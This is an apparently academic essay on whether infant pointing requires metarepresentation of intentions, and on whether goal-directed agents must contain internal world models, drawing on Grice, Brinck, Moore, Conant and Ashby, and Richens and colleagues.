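Testing whether an animal's behaviour is directed at a goal doesn't require the animal to report its mental states. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable without such reports. But Fulda points out that one can vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes as the goal would require. When a gazelle swerves left, the cheetah chasing it does too, and it would have gone right if the gazelle had. One can also keep the circumstances the same and change the goal, for instance by making a food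 worthless to a rat that has learned to work for it.

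## Why communicative intention is said to need representation, and who disagrees

A rat can press a lever for food without help, but an infant who wants a toy across the room needs someone to get it for her. If the toy is close, she can reach for it, and she succeeds when her hand closes on it. If she points at a distant toy and nobody is looking, she achieves nothing, because pointing can get her the toy only through another person. In *The pragmatics of imperative and declarative pointing*, Brinck (2004) recounts that the psychologist Jerome Bruner called ordinary reaching "reach-for-real" and pointing to obtain something "reach-to-signal".

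This isn't obviously a difference in kind, since the infant may simply have found that an adult works like a very long arm. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, asks why we don't say that any animal that does something on purpose is asking the universe to produce the result. We speak of communication only when both parties are sentient, but this restriction needs a reason. Bennett thinks a plausible reason is that communicating involves producing a belief, which only a sentient hearer can acquire. On this view, even "Hand me the stick" is meant to make the hearer believe that the speaker wants the stick. A speaker who intends this must have at least "a belief about a belief about a desire".

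### Grice's three intentions

The best-known account of what a communicator intends comes from Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957). Dark clouds mean rain, and if they really do mean rain, then it will rain. Someone who says "It's going to rain" also means that it will rain, but she may be wrong. Grice called her kind of meaning "non-natural", and he wanted his analysis of it to cover gestures as well as words. Scarafone (2021), in *Creating a Common Ground*, quotes the version from 1969, which has three clauses. Applied to an infant who points at a toy for her father, they are:

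1. She intends her father to look at the toy.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends him to look at the toy on the basis of recognising it.

The first intention is not enough for communication. In Grice's example, Smith secretly leaves John's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective believe that John is the murderer, but he has not told the detective anything. In Moore's *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, someone gets you to drink by salting your food and quietly moving your glass to where you will see it. A communicator, by contrast, wants you to recognise her intention.

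The third clause excludes cases in which this recognition makes no difference. Suppose the father's eyes follow the infant's arm automatically, as they might follow a ball, and he happens to realise that she wanted him to look. He looks at the toy, but not because he recognised her intention. Many philosophers now drop this clause. Moore, like others, replaces it with the requirement that the speaker not intend to deceive the hearer about the first two intentions.

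When Peter understood what Mary was telling him about the berries, his belief had four layers of representation, and Moore counts the same number for a point that informs. The father has only three layers to represent, because the infant just wants him to look at the toy. She intends him to believe that she intends him to look. The infant needs to represent only two layers, because she must have the outermost intention but does not have to represent it.

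These orders of representation are high for anyone, let alone a baby. Moore cites a study in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did only slightly better than chance with third-order representations of this kind, and no better than chance with fourth-order ones. Dan Sperber answers that humans have an innate capacity that makes such representations easy when we communicate. Moore objects that this only stipulates that evolution solved the problem at some point, without explaining how. The study is not decisive, since children might manage in conversation what they cannot manage in a test, and Moore allows that new methods could reveal more ability in younger children.

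Sperber and Deirdre Wilson restated Grice's idea in terms that many psychologists now use. As Csibra explains in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, a communicator's "informative intention" is to have some effect on the addressee by changing what she can perceive or infer. His "communicative intention" is to make that informative intention manifest to her. He can have an informative intention without a communicative one. In Scarafone's example, someone leaves his empty cup near the coffee machine, perhaps intending you to believe that he would like another coffee. You might come to believe this without recognising that he intended you to. A communicative intention, however, requires an informative one, because otherwise the communicator would have nothing to make manifest.

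Moore finds these labels misleading. If a "communicative intention" were an intention *to communicate*, the analysis would be circular, since it would use the idea it is supposed to explain. The term is harmless as long as it means only the intention to affect someone by getting them to recognise that one intends to affect them.

### The argument, and a weaker claim

The case for thinking that communication requires metarepresentation is now fairly simple:

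1. To communicate on purpose is to intend someone to recognise that one intends to affect them.
2. To intend this, one must represent what is in the other person's mind, including what they take one's own intention to be.
3. So communicating on purpose requires metarepresentation.

Anyone who accepts this argument must either credit infants with a sophisticated understanding of minds or deny that they communicate in Grice's sense. Michael Tomasello holds that infants do communicate in this sense and therefore have that understanding. Grice himself worried that he had described "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature". This was a problem for him because he hoped to explain the meaning of language by something that did not already depend on language. Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, points out that the standard account distinguishes apes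 from humans by requiring abilities that human infants also seem to lack, although infants evidently communicate. Scarafone reports that even Sperber has become unsure how far the account applies to infants.

A weaker claim is that a communicator needs to represent only the effect she wants. The pointing infant would have to represent her father handing her the toy, or looking at it, but not what he thinks she intends. This involves no metarepresentation, but it still requires representation, so Hutto and Myin would presumably reject it for infants who have no public symbols.

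The weaker claim is much easier to believe of a one-year-old, but it gives only a necessary condition. The person who salts your food to make you drink also represents the effect she wants. Anyone who stops at the weaker claim still has to explain how pointing differs from salting, which Grice's second clause was meant to do.

### From crying to pointing to words

In 1975 the psychologists Elizabeth Bates, Luigia Camaioni and Virginia Volterra described how children get from crying to talking. They borrowed their terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished three things: saying something, what one does *in* saying it, such as promising, and what one brings about *by* saying it, such as reassuring someone. Bates and her colleagues thought children master these three in reverse order.

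- At first, infants produce *perlocutions*, signals that have an effect on adults whether or not the infant intends it. *The Role of Common Ground on Object Use* gives the example of a six-month-old who makes a strident noise, to which a parent replies, "You are not happy, are you?" The parent treats the noise as a message, though it is unclear whether the infant meant anything by it.
- From about ten months, they produce *illocutions*. They use a conventional signal, such as pointing, on purpose, to do something that other people recognise.
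- Between about twelve and sixteen months, *locutions* emerge, as words begin to fill the place that gestures and sounds had in these exchanges.

The ages are rough, since Bates and her colleagues based their analysis on three Italian-speaking children, according to *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*.

They also distinguished two uses of pointing. An infant who points *imperatively* uses the adult to get something, such as a biscuit on a high shelf. An infant who points *declaratively* directs the adult's attention to something, such as a passing aeroplane. Bates thought that in declarative pointing the object is the means and the adult's attention is the goal. Later researchers divided declarative pointing into pointing to give someone useful information and pointing to share one's interest in something.

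The finger may look the same in all these cases. Brinck reports that Daniel Povinelli and Daniela O'Neill warn that researchers apply the distinction differently. Some go by the form of the gesture, and others by whether the infant looks back and forth between the object and the adult, although infants can point in any of these ways without alternating their gaze.

The word "declarative" is also odd here. Someone who states that a plane is overhead commits herself to that being true, but an infant who points at a plane makes no statement. Bates dealt with this by adopting a definition of a declarative as a command to assume information, then replacing "assume" with "attend to". This makes pointing at a plane a kind of command to look at it, which blurs the contrast with imperatives.

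The scheme describes what infants do and roughly when they do it, but it does not show that they have Grice's second intention. A ten-month-old could point on purpose, in a way her family understands, while representing only the effect she wants.

### Brinck on attention

Ingar Brinck, whose work with Gärdenfors distinguished cued from detached representations, thinks attention can explain much of what Griceans explain by higher-order thoughts. Brinck's *Attention and the Evolution of Intentional Communication* (2001) begins with the attention of a single creature. Attention is "goal-governed" when something in the creature's surroundings controls it, as when a loud bang makes you turn your head, and "goal-intended" when the creature controls it, as when you search a messy desk for your keys. A creature whose attention is goal-intended can attend to the same thing in different situations,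 and to different things in the same situation. If the sight of the desk always drew your eyes to the same spot, your attention would be goal-governed.

Goal-governed attention can spread through a group. When an antelope notices a predator, its behaviour attracts the attention of the others, and they may then notice the predator too. But if the predator has slipped out of sight by the time they look, the whole herd will be alert to nothing in particular. In Brinck's view, the other antelopes cannot follow the first one's gaze to find out what it was looking at.

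Brinck thinks intentional communication requires joint attention, in which each party must attend to the other as a creature that can attend and can direct its own attention. An infant can then direct her father's attention to a small grey toy that would not have attracted it otherwise.

Brinck denies that the infant has to represent her father's mind to do this. People show what they are attending to in their faces, gaze and posture. The infant and her father share the toy rather than their thoughts about it, and she can respond to his attention without thinking of it as a mental state.

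Brinck concedes that attention is not purely a matter of behaviour, because someone can see a thing without noticing it. This makes her position harder to defend. The infant will not know whether her father has noticed the toy if she tracks only the direction of his eyes, but if she tracks whether he has noticed it, she seems to keep some record of his state of mind, even if she reads it from his face. That record may be no richer than the single symbol Sperber imagined in an animal that detects another's wish to mate, and it would be much simpler than the three layers on the Gricean count.

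Brinck also keeps ordinary representation. She holds that goal-intended attention depends on perceptual concepts, which let a creature recognise the same object on different occasions. But the infant can point to a toy without being able to represent absent toys, because the toy is in front of her.

In her 2004 paper, Brinck applies these ideas to the two uses of pointing and disagrees with Bates, who thought that imperative and declarative pointing had much the same structure. Brinck argues that imperative pointing can rest on learned regularities. For example, a small child raises her arms when her mother reaches down to pick her up. The next time, the mother sees the raised arms and anticipates what the child wants, and the child comes to understand that raising her arms makes her mother respond. Reaching for things might turn into pointing in the same way.

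An infant who points imperatively must understand that the way adults are facing shows what they are attending to, that she can influence their attention, and that people are ready to act on what they attend to. But it doesn't matter to her whether her father recognises her intention or merely responds to her outstretched arm, as long as she gets the biscuit. Brinck adds that thinking about his intentions would waste effort, since what she wants is usually obvious.

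Declarative pointing, however, is "intersubjective". The infant and her father are equals with the common goal of sharing an object, and either of them can point. A child who has learned to raise her arms may know only her own part in the routine, but to learn to point declaratively she has to imitate, which means taking the other person's perspective. Brinck holds that the pointing succeeds only if the father responds because he is sensitive to the infant's intention to indicate something, but he need not represent this intention explicitly, since he can see it in what she does.

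Brinck is not entirely consistent about what counts as success. Elsewhere in the paper she says declarative pointing succeeds when the other person attends to the object because of the pointing. A father who automatically looks where the infant points would satisfy this condition, but not the stricter one. If the infant is content with his automatic glance at the plane, it is hard to see what makes her pointing more intersubjective than a request.

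Brinck's 2001 paper treats declaratives as a special case of imperatives, not a distinct way of communicating. An infant who points at a strange dog can watch how her father reacts, which helps her evaluate the dog and decide what to do about it. Since the ultimate aim is still to regulate behaviour, Brinck concludes that intentional communication is fundamentally imperative. In 2004, however, she says that imperative pointing need not be genuinely communicative.

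Part of this change is reclassification. By 2004, Brinck treats watching the father's reaction as one of many further effects that an infant may hope for, along with getting attention or sharing a feeling, and holds that the function of declarative pointing is only to indicate the object. This helpful distinction explains why researchers have described declarative pointing in so many ways, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If declaratives develop directly from imperatives, a child who can request things should already have most of what she needs to point things out. If the two depend on different kinds of learning, she might request things for a long time and never point anything out.

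In both papers, Brinck rejects the second premise of the argument for metarepresentation. One can intend another person to respond to one's intention, and be sensitive to theirs, by attending to what they visibly do. She also rejects the first premise for imperative pointing, at least if such pointing counts as communication.

### Knowing that one is being addressed

Csibra is concerned mainly with the recipient of communication. If a stranger looks at you and speaks in a language you don't know, you can tell that she wants to communicate something without knowing what. Csibra proposes that infants begin in a similar position, recognising that someone has an informative intention towards them but leaving its content blank, to be filled in later.

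This makes the task easier in two ways. The infant does not have to think about the contents of two intentions at once, one nested inside the other. And because the message "this is for you" is always the same, a fixed code can convey it, whereas she has to infer what a particular gesture is about.

Csibra calls the signals in this code "ostensive signals". They include eye contact, the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies, and responding in turn to what the baby does. To explain how turn-taking could reveal an intention, Csibra imagines a prisoner in solitary confinement who hears tapping in the wall. It might be mice, but if the tapping stops while he knocks and then starts again, he has reason to think that someone is trying to reach him, even though he cannot understand the taps.

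Infants respond to these signals very early. Csibra and his colleagues found that three-day-olds preferred a photograph of a face looking straight at them to one looking away, and that this preference disappeared when the faces were upside down. The preference does not show that a newborn attributes an intention to anybody, since a dog may run to a ringing telephone without any idea that someone is calling. Csibra accepts that, to show that infants treat these signals as more than a call for attention, one must show that they try to fill in the placeholder. The infant must also take the gesture that follows the eye contact as supplying the content of the intention that the eye contact signalled. Csibra thinks that the timing and location of the signals will usually make this possible.

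Of those who argue that communication demands less of infants, Csibra concedes the most to Grice. He accepts both premises of the argument and agrees that a communicative intention is an intention about another intention, but he rejects the assumption that recognising such an intention means working through the whole nested thought at once. Even if he is right, this does more to explain how an infant understands her father's pointing than how she points herself. Csibra says it isn't easy to test whether young children who point intend to make their informative intentions manifest.

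### Asking for a digging stick

Richard Moore also tries to give a less demanding account of producing a signal. In his example, you and I are early humans without language. I have found some tubers, and you are some way off, carrying the stick I need to dig them up. I could walk over and take it, but you might be annoyed. I could point at the ground, but you may not be looking. Jumping up and down would make you look, but you might not realise that I want something from you in particular, or what it is. The best plan is to catch your eye and then point.

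This plan has two parts, which Moore calls an act of address and a sign. Catching your eye is the act of address, and it makes my pointing overt. Pointing at the ground is the sign, and it expresses what I want you to do, which is Grice's first intention. According to Moore, someone who deliberately draws your attention to what she is doing intends you to know what she is doing, and this satisfies Grice's second clause without her needing a separate thought about your thoughts.

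The nested thought therefore divides into two simple ones. I intend you to attend and respond to my gesture, and I intend you to look at the ground. You have to grasp both intentions, but you don't have to grasp one as part of the other.

| Kind of pointing | Layers for the person who understands it | Layers for the person who points |
|---|---|---|
| To inform, as Sperber counts | 4 | 3 |
| To make someone look, as one nested thought | 3 | 2 |
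| To make someone look, divided as Moore proposes | 1 for each of two thoughts | 0 |

The figure of zero assumes that I can represent "you attend to my gesture" without representing your mind. This is reasonable if Brinck is right that attention is visible in behaviour, but the same worry about the difference between seeing and noticing applies.

Moore also denies that a communicator needs the concept of belief. One way to change what someone believes is to change what she has seen, so an infant can inform her father about a toy by getting him to look at it. Moore doesn't claim that all communication is this simple. To deceive someone, for example, a speaker may have to think about what the other person believes.

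This may no longer be Grice's second intention. A child who has learned that adults who look up are more likely to hand over biscuits might bang on the table, wait until her mother looks, and then stretch dramatically towards the biscuits. She has performed an act of address and produced a sign, but she may have no view about whether her mother recognises her intention. Davidson's traveller boarded a plane that was in fact bound for Ontario without intending to board one bound for Ontario. In the same way, the child might intend something that in fact makes her intention overt, without intending to make it overt.

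Moore would answer that the intention's function is what matters. A child's behaviour could provide some evidence of this function, because a child who understands what catching someone's eye is for should react differently to different failures. If her mother has not seen the gesture, the child should try harder to get her attention, and if her mother has seen it but misunderstood, the child should try another gesture. She need not be able to explain why. A child who had only a routine of banging and stretching might repeat it in both cases.

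Moore accepts the first premise of the argument and rejects the second. This also lets him reverse the order of development that is usually assumed. If simple communication requires so little, children and our ancestors could have communicated first and learned to think about minds as a result. Someone who can say "X saw that the food is gone" can put this sentence inside another to get "Y saw that X saw that the food is gone". On this view, language might have made complex metarepresentation possible, or at least much easier.

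### Playing before knowing the rules

Scarafone thinks that Moore's revision does not go far enough, and that the first premise is at fault. His argument starts from a well-known kind of counterexample to Grice. Alice is thinking of buying a house, and Ulrich thinks that it has rats. He doesn't want to tell her, so he lets some rats loose in it while she watches. He knows that she is watching, but she does not know that he knows. He intends her to believe that the house has rats, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe it partly for that reason. All three of Grice's clauses hold, yet Ulrich isn't communicating with Alice, because he is hiding part of what he is doing.

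One could add a fourth intention, that Alice recognise the second. But philosophers have constructed more devious examples that satisfy this condition too, and then one needs a fifth. To stop the regress, Stephen Schiffer appealed to mutual knowledge. If two people face each other across a table with a lit candle on it, each knows that the candle is there, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. According to Schiffer, neither has to think through every step, because each could infer any of them.

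Scarafone replies that people with limited minds could not have even this potential knowledge. If there is some chance of error at each step, the risk adds up, and at some point neither person is in a position to know the next step. Schiffer's account also relies on each person assuming that the other perceives and reasons normally, which infants may not do. Scarafone quotes the mother of an eleven-month-old called Anna. Anna would look her mother in the eye while throwing unwanted toast behind her own back, apparently confident that her mother couldn't see it.

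The objection to Moore is that he still needs something to make communication fully open. If he uses a notion like Schiffer's, his account is more demanding than it seems, and if he doesn't, he has to explain why it is still Gricean. Moore partly answers this by saying that eye contact puts two people in a position from which someone with the right abilities *could* infer all the further steps, whether or not those two people can. This avoids attributing an infinite series of thoughts to an infant. But it makes openness a feature of the situation rather than of what the infant intends, which is close to Scarafone's view.

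Scarafone's own account follows the linguist Bart Geurts in holding that people communicate mainly to share commitments, which allow them to coordinate what they do. Someone who promises to bring the bread commits herself to bringing it, and others are entitled to rely on her. A person can have commitments without knowing it, just as a child can learn to play a game before she knows its rules.

For example, an infant points at the place at the table where her highchair goes. A Gricean would say that she intends her father to recognise that she wants him to know where to put it. Scarafone suggests that she may only be pointing at what she expects to happen next. Her father says "Yes, that's where it goes" and puts the chair there, and she adjusts her expectations to what he says and does. Over many such exchanges, she comes to take part in a practice whose point she does not yet understand.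 She starts to reason about intentions and beliefs later, once she has enough language to ask why people say what they say.

*The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* describes a more radical objection to the Gricean picture, which is that looking for any mental act behind a meaningful signal may be a mistake, because it assumes that two processes, one mental and one physical, produce every utterance. Scarafone does not need to go so far. He accepts that intentions and beliefs often play a part in communication, and denies only that communicating *consists* in having intentions of Grice's kind.

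The commitment account explains well how a child can take part in something more complicated than she can think about, but it is less clear how a creature first comes to have commitments. Parents treat a newborn's cry as a request, but it would be strange to say that this commits the newborn to anything. Scarafone answers that infants begin to regulate their own behaviour by what they share with others. They do their part when someone picks them up, and once they have learned to obey a command, they tease adults by testing its limits. This answer still needs an account of how regulating one's behaviour by a commitment differs from having learned what usually happens next.

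The account also does not explain what an infant is trying to do when her father ignores her pointing and she points again, more insistently, while looking at him. She may know nothing about commitments and have no thoughts about his thoughts, but she presumably wants him to do something and will stop when he does it. The weaker claim about representation requires only this.

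## Does flexible pursuit of goals require an internal model?

An infant who keeps pointing until her father hands her the toy controls what happens, perhaps by representing only the effect she wants. Some theorists think control always requires an internal model, so a system that keeps a room warm must contain a model of the room, and one that gets to food by whatever route is open must contain a model of the routes. If they are right, far fewer systems could be agents without representing anything.

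Several theorems seem to support them. But "model" means something different in each, and not every meaning brings representation with it.

### The gardener and the greenhouse

The oldest of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They studied regulators, which respond to the state of some other system and so help to determine an outcome. Suppose a gardener regulates the temperature of a greenhouse. The weather varies, and she has four possible responses:

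| Weather | Heat fully | Heat gently | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | too hot | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | too hot | right |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, the average uncertainty about what it will be. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely and the gardener heats gently every day, the temperature is right a third of the time and too hot otherwise, so the entropy is about 0.92 bits. If she heats gently in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and opens the window in hot weather, the temperature is always right and the entropy is zero.

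If she tosses a coin on mild days to decide between heating gently and doing nothing, the temperature is right five times in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. She could lower it by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. The same reasoning applies to any regulator that lets one state of the system lead to different outcomes, so the best regulators never do this. They may still vary their responses to a state when the outcome is the same either way, but the variation achieves nothing. The simplest of them always responds to a given state in the same way, so its response is a function of the system's state, and this is all that the theorem proves.

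The slogan in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is much stronger than their theorem. A gardener who tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to open the window does as well as anyone, but her responses are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators are not models, and call them "unnecessarily complex".

Worse, a gardener who always heats fully also gets a perfect score, because the outcome is always the same, a greenhouse that is too hot. Her response is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that it never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator like this is no evidence of a model. Even the sensible gardener's rule only pairs today's weather with a response, and she could follow it without any idea of what would happen if she left the window open overnight.

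Conant and Ashby saw that one could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition of "model". They still thought their theorem implied that the brain must model its environment. But if a fixed response to each situation counts as a model, so does a set of reflexes.

A more demanding result from control theory, the internal model principle, concerns controllers that counteract disturbances from an environment they cannot affect. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out its assumptions, one of which they find hard to motivate. If the assumptions hold and the controller always ends up keeping the system in its target states, then the controller's states change in step with the environment's, which makes them a better candidate for a model. But Baltieri and colleagues show that this model corresponds to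 a very limited kind of reasoner, whose beliefs change over time without depending on what it observes, like those of someone who tracks the tide from a printed table and never looks at the sea.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask when an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs that it updates consistently. They drop the idea that a regulator must resemble what it regulates.

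A thermostat controls a heater in a house that warms by one degree at each step if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and sets the heater for the next step: on if the reading is 19 degrees or less, off if it is 20 or more. An observer decides that anything from 18 to 21 degrees is good. If the heater is on at 18 or 19, or off at 20 or 21, the house will stay in that range forever. The observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is 18 or 19 whenever the heater is on, and 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

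These beliefs also change as they should. A person who believed it was 18 or 19 degrees, and had the heater on, would expect 19 or 20 next. If she then read 19, she would conclude it was exactly 19. The thermostat keeps the heater on, so its new "belief" is that it is 18 or 19. This is vaguer than her conclusion but consistent with it, which is enough because Virgo and colleagues allow a believer to forget. They prove that an agent can keep things within the good range, from some starting point, if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met.

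The theorem does not rely on Conant and Ashby's notion of the simplest regulator. It also applies to systems that regulate themselves, so an observer can interpret an animal that keeps itself warm as having beliefs about its surroundings.

Virgo and colleagues' account also covers doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, and one can interpret it as always believing that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. They call this model trivial because the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place many systems in between.

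The beliefs also depend on what the observer chooses to treat as the agent, its goal, and its way of achieving that goal. The thermostat would also keep the house in the good range if it only ever encountered two temperatures, with the heater on at 19 and off at 20. An observer who concentrates on these two combinations can say that the thermostat is always certain of the exact temperature. Nothing in the device favours one interpretation over the other, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because the observer can ascribe only beliefs that fit how the device behaves. Virgo and colleagues compare this with Dennett's view that the patterns we pick out when we ascribe beliefs are real.

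The theorem thus rests on few assumptions, but it applies too widely to be of much help to those who think that control requires representation. Even a thermostat can be ascribed "beliefs", and these can be false, as when the windows blow open and the temperature falls to 12 degrees. However, the theorem does not show that anything inside the thermostat guides the heater *by* standing for the temperature.

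Gallagher and van Gelder could accept the result too, because the beliefs come from the dynamics, which already explain what the thermostat does. But they can't cite Brooks's robots as regulators that nobody could consistently describe as having a model.

### What an agent's bets reveal

Keeping a house warm is a single, fixed goal, whereas Hurley's animals pursue different ends and change their means. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about agents with many goals, and they mean something much richer by a "world model". It is an estimate, for each action in each situation, of how likely every possible next situation is. Anyone who had it could predict the consequences of a whole series of actions. The theorem makes these assumptions:

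- The environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
- A goal is a sequence of things to bring about now, next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and alert her.
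- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.
- The agent does not choose at random.

Nothing here requires the agent to plan, or to have learned in any particular way.

An example shows how one could recover a model from such an agent's choices. A robot is in a building with two rooms joined by a door. The door sticks when the robot pushes it from the first room, so the robot gets through with probability 0.7. Pushing from the second room always works. The robot can also flash a red or a green lamp, which leaves it in the same room.

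If we did not know the figure of 0.7, we could try to find it by giving the robot goals. We would let it choose between two options: flash red and then get through the sticking door *at most* k times in ten attempts, or flash green and then get through *more than* k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its choice of lamp is a bet on whether it will get through more than k times.

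| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red when k reaches 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from 7 and divide by the ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. We could recover the whole model by doing the same for every action in every state.

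An imperfect robot makes the switch harder to interpret. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt has two steps and the lamp adds one. With δ at 0.5, the error is at most about 0.20. A hundred attempts lower that limit to about 0.065. Making goals four times as deep roughly halves the maximum error. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate, so even an agent with a δ of 0.99 must fit an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals. The agent doesn't need to know much about rare events, though, since an estimate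 of a very small probability can be wrong by a large factor and still satisfy the bound.

An agent with only immediate goals, however, has to know which action is best but not how good that action is. If the robot has to be in the second room after one action, it should push, whether the door opens seven times in ten or once in a hundred. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind need not put any limit on the probabilities.

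They also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the depth of the goals rose from 10 to 200, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, but not that agents built without one acquire it.

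### A demanding kind of success

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who wanted robots to use the world as its own model. But Brooks's robots had a few fixed goals and could not be given new ones. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) deals with a case closer to his, an agent that perfectly maximises a single reward. Such an agent's choices contain only part of the information about its environment, and one can calculate how much.

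It may also be too much to expect an agent to be equally competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get deeper. (Their proof covers only agents that choose by the present state and the goal, with no memory of their past actions, which is a serious restriction when a goal has many steps.) They therefore ask which parts of an environment an agent must get right, and show how to certify these parts one at a time. In one of their mazes, an agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door in certified places, but wandered in circles when they put a pen and paper in places that had failed certification.

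This is a more believable picture of an animal, which may know the way to its water hole well but know almost nothing about much of the surrounding country. It also means that when an agent does badly, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it has a false model or plans badly. Lu and colleagues show that, in such cases, one can construct a false model of the world on which the same behaviour would count as competent.

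*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see which state they are in. The second extension is surprising because an agent that can't tell one room from another would seem unable to reveal how often a door opens.

Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to navigate, because it can move at random and eventually make all the attempts it needs. Its only intelligent decision is the first, when it judges which outcome is more likely. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know the probabilities.

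The robot with the lamps also mostly answers questions about a door. Unsurprisingly, an agent that correctly answers enough questions about probabilities must have information about them. A rat that takes another route when its usual one is blocked is flexible in Hurley's sense, but it may need to know only that the other route leads to the food, not how often it does.

### Recoverable and represented

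Even if an agent satisfies every assumption, the theorem is about its policy, the rule that connects each history and goal with an action. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example in planning. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, similarly leaves open whether, or how, the agent represents the model internally. Saying that a policy contains a model does not answer these questions, since, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, one can view any policy as implicitly containing a model.

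Two robots could make the same bets about the sticking door, and we would recover 0.65 from both. The first stores an estimate of how often the door opens and works out each bet from it. The second has a table with a separate entry for each value of k, and it learned each entry by winning and losing that bet.

A realist will say that only the first robot represents how likely the door is to open. It has a state that stands for this probability, guides the robot's bets because it stands for it, and could be wrong. The second robot might have representations too, since on Dretske's account of use, an entry might represent that green is the better bet when k is 6. But nothing in that robot stands for the probability that explains why all the entries are as they are. We worked out that probability ourselves, as a forester works out a tree's age from its rings.

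An instrumentalist will at first treat the robots alike, because the same ascription predicts the behaviour of both. But suppose someone planes the door so that it opens nine times in ten. After a few dozen pushes, the first robot will revise its estimate and change several bets at once. The second will keep losing each bet until it has corrected the entry for that bet. The ascription now predicts the first robot's behaviour well and the second's badly. So an instrumentalist who looks at enough behaviour will often agree with the realist, though for a different reason.

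The second robot is arguably not a serious possibility. Two rooms and three actions already allow about seven million three-step sequences, and joining any of these with "or" makes a further goal. No animal or machine could store a separate entry for each goal. An agent that succeeded at nearly all of them would have to derive its choices from something more compact, and a stored model is an obvious candidate.

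This is probably the realist's best use of the theorem's assumptions, but it does not rest on the theorem. We needed only the ten or so bets about the door to recover the probability, and a table can easily hold those. A table becomes implausible only because the agent's competence is so broad, and even if that breadth requires something more compact, it need not be a model.

Many artificial agents compute a value for each action, which estimates how well things will go if they take it, and then choose the action with the highest value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which one can recover a model of the environment from these values. This connects the model more closely to the agent's internal states, because the agent uses the values itself. But it uses them to choose actions, and it may never recover a model from them as the researchers do.

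A representation must also be capable of being wrong. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, so the recovered model can't be far from the truth. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, which may be false. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it, which is what their opponents deny.

### The governor and the bacterium

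Watt's governor has one goal and cannot be given another, so the world-model theorem does not apply to it. It is also error-controlled, in Conant and Ashby's term, because its arms move only after the engine's speed has changed. They thought this kind of regulation primitive. By contrast, a cow exposed to icy air starts to produce more heat before her blood has cooled, because her skin detects the cold that would cause the error.

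An observer who divided time into steps could interpret the governor as believing, at each arm angle, that the engine's speed lies within a certain range. This interpretation is not trivial, because the belief changes with the angle. An instrumentalist can accept it but has little reason to use it, because van Gelder's equation predicts the arms' motion better. A realist who agrees with Bechtel will say that the angle represents the engine's present speed. Even then, the governor has no world model, because nothing in it represents what *would* happen if the valve opened further.

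The bacterium is a better test, because many people regard it as an agent. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers only systems without randomness, and a bacterium tumbles at random. They think it would be easy to extend the theorem to systems with several possible outcomes, ignoring their probabilities. An observer could then interpret the bacterium as having beliefs about the sugar around it.

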